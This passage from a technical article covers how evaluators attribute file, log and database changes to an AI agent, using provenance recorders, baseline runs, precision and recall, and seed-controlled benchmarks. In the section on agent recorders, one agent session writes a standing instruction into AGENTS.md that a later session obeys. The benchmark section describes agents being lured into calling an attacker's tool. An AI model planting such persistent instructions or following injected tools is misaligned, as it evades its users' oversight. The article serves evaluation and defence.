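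The kernel's security checks don't automatically meet this standard, because Linux developers placed them to control access, not to follow information. According to Pasquier, Han and colleagues, an analysis of the kernel's source code showed that a few more checks would cover all the flows between kernel objects. CamFlow's developers maintain a patch that adds them. They also use the source code to generate a model of the edges each system call should produce, and check the model by hand.

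Even a perfect recorder of this kind captures only what enters and leaves a process. It can show that the database server received two queries and wrote one page, but not which query changed the page. CamFlow treats every earlier input as a possible source of information in every later output, and it treats memory shared by several processes in a similar way. PostgreSQL normally handles each connection in a separate process but keeps table pages in memory that all these processes share, so the separate processes don't keep the agent's query apart from the shop program's order.

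### How one request implicates everything after it

Suppose a server handles 1,000 unrelated requests and writes one file for each. Request 101 comes from the agent. Tracing forward connects the agent to the files for requests 101 to 1,000. That makes 900 files, 899 of which are false attributions. Tracing backward from the last file leads to all 1,000 requests, only one of which mattered. In total, the graph implies

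1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

dependencies between a request and a file, of which 1,000 are real.

The error also spreads to other programs. If a backup program reads one of the 899 files, everything it writes afterwards appears to depend on the agent too. This is called dependency explosion, and it can make a graph useless even when the recorder captured every event correctly. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that analysts may face graphs with more than a million edges.

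A small number of objects create most of these connections. In one dataset that *ProHunter* (2026) examined, over 99% of nodes had fewer than ten edges. On the example machine, the exceptions would include the database server, the logging daemon and shared files such as the shell's history. Learning more about a few programs can therefore help an evaluator a lot.

### Splitting a process into units of work

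Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, observed that long-running programs usually have a main loop. A web server repeats the same steps for each request, and an email program does so for each message. They examined 94 programs, including four database servers, and found such a loop in all of them. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit:

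1. It runs the program on a few typical tasks to find the loop, along with the instructions that hand work from one unit to another through memory.
2. It modifies the program so that it logs the start of each unit and these handovers. It doesn't need the source code.
3. When BEEP traces a change, it follows edges between units instead of between whole processes.

In the example with 1,000 requests, tracing forward from the agent's request would then lead to one file instead of 900.

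Handovers matter because one unit often receives a request and another completes it. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Firefox downloaded a malicious file in one thread and saved it in another. In between, Firefox was active on 21 harmless connections, so anyone who picked the connection closest in time to the save would have blamed the wrong website. An evaluator who matches an agent's query with the database's next write could make the same mistake.

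For a broader test, someone outside the team used a computer with BEEP for 24 hours. Lee and colleagues then traced each of 100 randomly chosen files backward and a simulated attack forward. The table gives the combined number of processes, files and communication channels in each graph.

| Trace | Without BEEP | With BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Backward from 100 files, average | 485 | 36 |
| Backward from a program downloaded through a phishing email | 317 | 18 |
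| Forward from an attack on a file server | 860 | 5 |

In the attack on the file server, the attacker edited `.bash_history`, where the shell saves a user's past commands. Every shell the user opened afterwards read this file, so everything the user did appeared to depend on the attacker. BEEP separated the unit that read the history from the units that ran new commands. An agent that works under a person's account can make that person's later work appear to depend on the agent just by leaving its commands in the history.

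Programs ran less than 1.4% slower with BEEP, and their logs grew by 12% on average. A graph also shrinks when it loses real links, so the large reductions alone don't prove that the smaller graphs are right. BEEP kept the necessary links in the attack cases, where Lee and colleagues knew the correct answer, but for the 100 files they compared only graph sizes. BEEP may miss a handover if nothing like it occurred during training.

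BEEP looks for handovers within one process, but PostgreSQL can change a page in one process and write it to disk from another. Unless someone adds the link between the two processes, BEEP could correctly isolate the agent's query but fail to connect it to the data file.

Later systems define units in other ways. With *MPI*, developers mark the data structures that represent a task, such as a browser tab. This avoids training, and *MPI* reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead than with BEEP. *autoMPI*, by Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, automates the search for these structures. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* describes a method for Windows that finds units in the system's existing event logs without modifying the programs.

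### Data flow, application logs and pruning

Another remedy is to track data inside a program. A tracker labels the bytes of the agent's query when they arrive and copies the label whenever an instruction copies or combines those bytes. If the server writes a page containing a labelled row, the row came from the agent. This is more precise than splitting the program into units, but tracking every instruction takes a lot of memory and processing time. Some systems therefore record the program's inputs while it runs and track the data later in a replay.

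Data tracking can miss influence that doesn't copy any data. Suppose the agent's test adds a row reserving the last item, and the shop program reads that row and writes "sold out". None of those characters came from the agent, but its row determined which message appeared. A tracker can also follow such decisions, but then it labels far more data.

For a database, the easiest solution is often to use its own log. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues added a special file to CamFlow to which programs such as PostgreSQL can send their log messages. CamFlow attaches each message to the version of the process that wrote it, so a reader can see what the process was doing at that point. If the harness also gives the agent's database connection a recognisable name, and PostgreSQL includes that name when it logs queries, the evaluator can identify the agent's `INSERT` directly from the log. The evaluator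 still has to match the query to the changed row, for example by its primary key.

Many lines in `syslog` already contain the name and number of the process that sent the message. Comparing these with the list of the agent's processes identifies most of the 15 relevant lines in change 5. This comparison misses lines in which a daemon reports something it did for the agent, such as the database server's warning about a slow query, unless the warning includes the connection's name.

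Such a log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. *GRADE* (2026) addresses this by grading each dependency in an agent's graph by whether the system observed it, a program disclosed it or an analyst assumed it. In change 7, the kernel observed the message to the server, PostgreSQL disclosed the query, and a link based only on timing would be an assumption.

Pruning removes edges that are unlikely to matter. Pasquier, Han and colleagues report that earlier work on pruning during capture reduced graphs by up to 89%. King and Chen suggest leaving out events that give one program little control over another. For example, if listing the files in `/tmp` counted as an edge, any program that listed them would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there. They warn that pruning can remove an essential step. Ignoring `.bash_history` would have prevented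 the explosion in Lee and colleagues' test, but would also have hidden the file that the attacker edited.

### Recorders for AI agents

Recent systems add the model's responses to the graph. AgentLoupe, the recorder by Bao and colleagues that labels files as well as processes, starts a new label for each prompt. Bao and colleagues tested this with `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. In one session, an agent added an instruction to the file to run a certain command whenever a user made an ordinary request. A later session read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file but kept their labels separate. This limits the explosion, since otherwise everything the second session did would have become part of the first.

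This helps less with the database server, which doesn't receive a new prompt between queries. AgentLoupe passes labels through sockets, so the server could keep the agent's label while it handles the shop program's next order. An administrator can make labels expire after a set time, but a short limit might remove the label before the server writes the agent's row to disk. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that dependency explosion is still a risk.

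Agent-Warden would miss change 7 for a different reason. It marks files that the agent's processes write and passes the mark to any process that reads them, but it doesn't yet follow sockets or pipes. Cui and colleagues also warn that a file's mark lasts only while the kernel keeps its record of the file in memory. The mark can disappear when memory runs low, and it always disappears at a restart. A scheduled job that reads one of the agent's files a week later may therefore look like background activity.

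Other systems record the agent's decisions instead of all the computer's activity. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) combines prompts, responses, decisions and workflow tasks in one graph, so a user can trace an incorrect output back to an earlier decision. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar record of tool calls and their effects within its own software, but isn't meant to cover the whole machine. Neither record would include the server's later write unless the database reported it. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), lists realistic benchmarks for execution traces as an open problem.

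### When a path is not a cause

Even a precise path shows only that the agent could have influenced a change. For example, if the agent's test reads a price from the database and then writes a report, there is a path from the database to the report, even if the report would have been the same at any price. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents that make decisions together, states that provenance recorded at runtime can't establish whether a different input would have changed the outcome.

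The agent can also affect another program without a recorded path between them, as when a compilation it runs delays the log rotation. If a recorder added an edge between every pair of programs that compete for the processor, almost everything would be connected.

To find out whether something was necessary, one can run the session again without it. Neuhaus and Zeller's *Isolating Intrusions by Automatic Experiments* describes Malfor, a program that does this for attacks. Malfor records the system calls of a group of processes, then replays the attack with some of them missing. If the attack still succeeds, the missing processes weren't necessary.

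In one example, Malfor replayed an attack on a small server with some processes removed, to find which ones the attack needed. The server had 32 processes, one of which created a file that indicated a break-in. Testing every combination would have taken more than four billion replays, so Malfor removed large groups first and divided a group further when the attack failed without it. After 14 replays, which took about six minutes, it had found the three necessary processes: the command that started the server, the main server process and the worker that created the file. This is good evidence that the method works on a simple server. But a program may behave differently when another is missing, and Malfor doesn't replay signals from outside, such as a user interrupting a program.

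For an agent's session, the evaluator should do a baseline run that leaves out the agent's commands but keeps the database server running and the other programs' requests the same. Leaving out the server would stop every program from inserting rows, not just the agent. The table compares what a provenance graph and this baseline run would show for five changes.

| Change | Path from the agent? | Same result without the agent? | Explanation |
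|---|---|---|---|
| Row that the agent's test inserted | yes | no | the agent caused it |
| Shop order placed after the agent's query | yes | yes, apart from its row number | the same server handled both |
| List of software updates that the agent downloaded | yes | yes | the timer's job would have downloaded it |
| Log rotation that came late | no | no | the agent kept the processor busy |
| Package lists that a timer refreshed | no | yes | background change |

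The answers are almost the same for the shop order and the list of updates, although the agent downloaded the list and had nothing to do with the order. Only a more detailed record, such as the database's query log, can tell the two cases apart.

A baseline run can settle the but-for question if the result is stable and the evaluator can reproduce the conditions. Neuhaus and Zeller, in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains in Computer Systems*, likewise limit Malfor to effects that are observable and reliably reproducible. For change 7, the evaluator would restore the 10:00 snapshot, resend the shop program's recorded orders without running the agent, and compare the rows, not the whole data file. If the agent's row is missing from every repetition, the agent caused it.

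Such a run may be impossible if nobody saved a snapshot, or if the result depended on which of two nearly simultaneous requests arrived first. The evaluator can then report the path as possible influence, along with any requests from other programs that lead to the same change.

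## Combining the methods and testing the result

A record of system calls shows which process made a change, and a baseline run shows whether the change would have happened without the agent. An evaluator who has both can look up each change in this table.

| | Same change in the baseline run | Not in the baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| One of the agent's processes made it | the agent did it, but it would have happened anyway | agent-caused |
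| Another process made it | background | an indirect effect of the agent, or a rare background change |

"Same change" means the same final value, after normalising times and random names. If a file changed in both runs but in different ways, the evaluator splits it into lines or rows and looks up each one.

If the agent's process made a change that does not appear in the idle-run baseline, the but-for test and the lineage test both attribute it to the agent. Both tests can still be wrong. For example, if the aim is to judge only the model's choices and the idle run left out the harness, both wrongly count the harness's session log as the agent's change.

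**Agent's process, also in the baseline.** One example is the list of software updates that the agent downloaded a minute before a timer would have. The evaluator should report both that the agent's process made the change and that the change also appears in the baseline.

A change is background if another process made it and it also appears in the baseline. The trace is still worth checking, since it can reveal an edit by the agent that a daemon later overwrote.

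Changes that were made by another process and don't appear in the baseline need more evidence. If the provenance graph shows a path from the agent to the change, and an entry in the daemon's own log supports it, this suggests that the agent caused the change indirectly. If there is no path, the scheduler's log or older idle runs may show that the machine sometimes makes the change by itself. The evaluator can also restore the first snapshot and repeat the session without the agent's commands. If the cause is still unclear, the verdict should be "undetermined", because forcing a choice risks blaming the agent for a change it didn't cause or missing one it did.

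The table doesn't cover changes that the agent prevented, such as a log rotation that came late. The evaluator has to find those by searching the baseline's state diff for entries that are missing from the agent's diff.

### Verdicts on the ten changes

Suppose the evaluator has a complete trace of the example session and a clone of the machine that ran from 10:00 to 10:12 without the agent's commands. The last column shows the result if the evaluator instead uses only an ignore list, which hides changes to logs, caches, package lists, database files and access times, and attributes every other change to the agent.

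| Change | Agent's process? | In the idle clone? | Verdict | Ignore list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited source file | yes | no | agent-caused | correct |
| 2. Rewritten lockfile | yes | no | agent-caused | correct |
| 3. Test-runner cache | yes | no | agent-caused | missed |
| 4. npm packages | yes | no | agent-caused | missed |
| 5. System log | no | yes, without 15 of the lines | 15 lines agent-caused, 25 background | misses the 15 lines |
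| 6. Package lists | no | yes | background | correct |
| 7. Database file | no | yes, without the test's row | row agent-caused, hint bits undetermined | misses the row |
| 8. Synced configuration | no | yes | background | false attribution |
| 9. New access times | yes | no | agent-caused | missed |
| 10. Deleted pip cache | yes | no | agent-caused | missed |

Changes 5 and 7 look like background until the evaluator examines the parts of each file separately. Process numbers identify the source of most of the 15 log lines. The database server's warning about a slow query has no process number, but it is also missing from the clone's log. The test's row is missing from the clone's database, and the query log contains the agent's `INSERT`. The source of the hint bits remains undetermined because neither the kernel nor the query log records which query set them, but this matters little.

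Change 6 is easy to classify only because the clone ran at the same time. If the evaluator had 59 older idle runs instead, there would be a 61% chance that none included the daily job. If none did, the change would look like a possible indirect effect, and the evaluator would have to rely on the trace, which leads to a timer and not to the agent.

Most readers lose little when the ignore list hides changes 3, 4 and 9, but the rule that hides the test's row in change 7 would also hide the deletion of a customer table. Ignore rules therefore work better after attribution, when they are used only to select which of the agent's changes a reader needs to see.

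### Planting known changes

In an ordinary session, nobody knows the correct verdicts, so a test of the whole pipeline needs a session in which somebody does:

1. Write a fixed list of commands and have a stand-in for the model issue them through the real harness.
2. Start another program, outside the agent's family of processes, that makes background writes.
3. Include hard cases, such as a row inserted through a database server, a scheduled job that the agent installs, a server it leaves running, and a file that both programs edit.
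4. Choose the times at random, and keep the record of who did what where the pipeline can't read it.
5. Compare the pipeline's verdicts with that record.
6. Run some sessions with no agent commands at all, in which every attribution to the agent is false.

Let *TP* be the number of changes that the pipeline correctly attributes to the agent, *FP* the number of false attributions and *FN* the number of missed changes. Then

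precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

Precision is the share of reported changes that the agent caused, and recall is the share of the agent's changes that the report contains. Undetermined changes need their own count. An undetermined change that the agent made should count as missed when calculating recall, since otherwise a pipeline could score well by marking every difficult case as undetermined.

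The record of correct answers is hard to write because one planted `npm install` creates thousands of files. Running each planted action alone in a quiet container shows what it changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests a similar method for agents' execution records, using a reference harness that logs everything. To check dependencies, it suggests altering each candidate and replaying the run to see whether the later step changes. The survey found no agreed definition of accuracy for such records, partly because people can draw several defensible graphs of one execution. State diffs avoid some of this difficulty if the evaluator fixes the unit, the time window and the test beforehand. The but-for test and the lineage test still need separate records of correct answers because they give different answers for some changes, such as those to the list of software updates.

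Published tests of recorders for agents haven't gone this far. When Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden, they did not count incorrect links, so their result doesn't measure precision. Bao and colleagues call for testing AgentLoupe in experiments where the chain of events is known.

If a planted background change goes wrong, an evaluator could blame the agent for it. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *EnvOS* for agents that use office software. In one of their tasks, the location of a clinic appointment changes after the agent has seen the old one. Before testing any agent, they check that the change happens at the right moment, only once and without altering other records, and that a scripted solution can still complete the task.

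Kadu and colleagues also corrupted the records of some runs to test whether their grading would detect it. The grading accepted none of the 26 records with corruptions designed from the grading rules alone as clean. In a second set, generated externally, it detected 25 of 39, while simple log checks detected 4. This gap is a good reason for someone other than the pipeline's developers to choose some of the planted changes.

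### When background changes far outnumber the agent's

Suppose a state diff has 10,050 entries, of which the agent caused 50 and background activity caused 10,000. A pipeline based on the trace finds 98% of the agent's changes and wrongly attributes 1% of the background changes to it. Its report then contains 49 correct entries and 100 false ones, so its precision is 49/149, or 33%, even though the pipeline classified 99% of all changes correctly.

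In general, if the agent caused a share *π* of the changes, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of background changes that the pipeline blames on the agent, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

When *π* is small, precision depends far more on *f* than on *r*. In this example, even perfect recall would raise precision only to 50/150, while reaching 90% would require *f* to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. Intrusion detection has the same problem, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Axelsson concludes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives an example in which 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time about both attacks and normal traffic, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

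Combining methods can reduce *f* considerably. Suppose subtracting a baseline finds 96% of the agent's changes and leaves 5% of the background changes in the report, and that its errors are independent of the trace's errors.

| Attribute a change to the agent if | Correct | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trace points to the agent | 49 | 100 | 33% | 98% |
| the baseline lacks the change | 48 | 500 | 9% | 96% |
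| both | 47 | 5 | 90% | 94% |

These rates are invented, and real errors won't be fully independent, as the harness's session log shows. Requiring agreement also leaves 593 changes on which the two methods disagree. The evaluator shouldn't simply discard these, because the agent made three of them. Grouping them by the process that made them helps, since a single daemon may have made hundreds.

Counting files can also make a pipeline look better than it is. If the agent installs an npm package with 8,000 files and deletes one important document, a pipeline that misses only the deletion has a recall of 99.99%. The evaluator should therefore calculate precision and recall separately for each kind of change and list the changes the pipeline missed.

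### Testing a recorder one system call at a time

A pipeline can't attribute a change correctly if its recorder never captured the relevant event. Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019), in *ProvMark*, describe a program that tests this for recorders that build provenance graphs. It uses the same idea as a baseline run, with a single system call in place of the agent:

1. A developer writes a short program and compiles it twice, with and without the call under test. To test closing a file, for example, both versions open the file but only one closes it explicitly.
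2. ProvMark runs each version several times with the recorder switched on.
3. For each version, it looks for two graphs of the same shape and discards graphs that match no other. It then removes properties that differ between the two, such as times and process numbers.
4. It finds the graph of the version without the call inside the graph of the version with it, and subtracts the matching part. What remains is how the recorder represents the call. If nothing remains, the test did not detect the call.

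Chan and colleagues tested the recorders CamFlow, SPADE (using audit records) and OPUS, which intercepts programs' calls to the standard C library. The counts below come from the results listed in *ProvMark*, which cover 44 system calls with the recorders close to their default settings.

| Kind of call | Calls tested | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 23 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Processes | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
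| Permissions and ownership | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Pipes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

The totals are almost equal, but the gaps would affect attribution very differently. OPUS didn't record reads or writes by default, so it would miss an agent changing a file's contents. SPADE didn't record changes to a file's owner, and CamFlow didn't record the creation of symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

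SPADE also failed to connect processes created by the `vfork` call to their parents, although it did record them. This happened because the audit subsystem reports a call only when it finishes, and by the time `vfork` finishes, the child has already made calls of its own. The test counts this as a success, but a pipeline that follows the agent's descendants through SPADE's graph would lose the child and everything it started.

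Some failures come from ProvMark itself. None of the recorders passed the tests for `exit` and `kill`, because every program exits anyway and a killed program doesn't end normally. A graph counted as "correct" if the recorder's developers accepted it, and several of them were co-authors. There was no independent standard, and the recorders differed even on a file rename, which produced two nodes in SPADE's graph, about a dozen in OPUS's, and only the new path in CamFlow's.

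These versions are now old, so the results are more useful as a list of things to test than as a guide to which recorder to choose. The tests also exposed software bugs, including a SPADE filter that had no effect because it looked for the wrong property names. An evaluator could repeat such tests after every update.

ProvMark can't test a whole agent session. It handled sequences of 10 to 20 system calls, and matching larger graphs can take exponentially longer. It also assumes that a program does the same thing every time it runs. *Provenance expressiveness benchmarking on non-deterministic executions* (Chan, Cheney and Bhatotia) proposes an extension for programs whose behavior varies between runs. Discarding graphs that match no other is reasonable when testing one call, but in an agent's session it would remove the rare background changes that are hardest to attribute.

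### Seeds and orderings that change the results

A comparison between two agents can be wrong even when every change is correctly attributed, if something unrelated to either agent affects what they do. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* calls this content-free state. Its main test used Agent Security Bench, which has 400 cases. In each case, an agent has two useful tools and an attacker's tool. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool and gets the result the attacker wanted.

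The benchmark stored the tools' names in a Python set, whose order depends on a random hash seed. Repeating a run with the same seed changed nothing, but using a different seed changed some of the verdicts. Across seven models, the average share that changed ranged from 2.3% to 14.2%, and it reached 17% for one pair of seeds. The overall success rate of the attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because many of the changed verdicts cancelled out. In 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order of tools, the verdict never differed.

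Sorting the tools by name made the order consistent but introduced a bias. The attackers' tools had names starting with capital letters, which the computer sorts first. Attacks on the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reverse order.

The study proposes a procedure called TARE:

1. **Declare** which details should make no difference, such as the seed and the order of tools.
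2. **Strip** out their influence where possible. TARE shuffles the tools using a random key that the evaluator draws and records, so neither the seed nor the tools' naming style decides the order.
3. **Measure** what remains. Repeat a run with nothing changed, then with a different seed or order, and count the verdicts that differ.
4. **Attribute** an effect to the agent, attack or defence only if it is larger than these details could have produced.
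5. **Report** the results along with the declared details and any failed runs.

For the fourth step, let Δ be the difference in success rate between two systems, and let *m*_A and *m*_B be the shares of their verdicts that change with the seed. TARE attributes the difference only if

|Δ| > *m*_A + *m*_B

for both of the seeds it tried. One defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. But the seed changed 59 of the undefended model's 400 verdicts and 44 of the defended model's, so the margin was 25.8 points and the effect failed the test. A warning placed around the task lowered the rate for Mistral-Nemo-12B by 26.2 and 25.1 points, against a margin of 6.2, and passed. Only 5 of 18 combinations of defence and model did.

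The margin is deliberately strict. It is set as if every changed verdict could count against the effect, so a defence can fail the test and still have an effect. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested with and without the repeated task under the same eight random tool orders, the defence lowered the rate by 4.8 points (*p* = 0.016). Changing the seed altered between 7 and 59 of each model's 400 verdicts under the original order, but none under the order shuffled with a key.

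The study also planted known effects to check which statistical tests would detect them. It artificially made some attacks fail, lowering the success rate by 3 points. Comparing six runs with six others detected the drop in all 2,000 trials, while comparing single runs detected it in 29.5%.

Much of this applies to reports of side effects, which would declare details such as each session's start time, the order of names in a directory and the machine used. Suppose one model leaves an unrequested change in 15% of tasks and another in 9%. If starting at a different time changes the result in 4% of the first model's tasks and 3% of the second's, the difference between the models would have to exceed the sum of 7 points, and it is only 6. Giving both models the same randomly chosen start times and averaging over several of them would make the comparison more sensitive.

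Failed and inactive runs also need care, because they can make an agent look safe. In four runs of the security benchmark, the server rejected every request, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. TARE marks such cases as inconclusive. Similarly, a session that crashes before its first command leaves the machine unchanged, so the agent appears careful. An agent can also look safer by doing less. With the warning around the task, 69% of the attacks that no longer worked on Mistral-Nemo-12B ended without a tool call. Reports should therefore give the number of tasks the agent completed alongside the count of side effects.

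The percentages may not apply to other benchmarks or models, because most of them come from one security benchmark and from models that the researchers could run on their own servers. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's public service, where 13.8% of verdicts changed between identical runs, and they could not separate the seed's effect from this variation.

These repeats can miss how much a task's wording affects the result. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a function correctly. Over ten identical runs, the result varied for only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks. They then made trivial changes to the requests, such as removing extra spaces or adding a neutral label. The average scores barely changed, but the models passed different tasks, and the typical variation was 11 to 58 times as large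 as between identical runs. An evaluator who compares two models' side effects should therefore try several wordings of each task.
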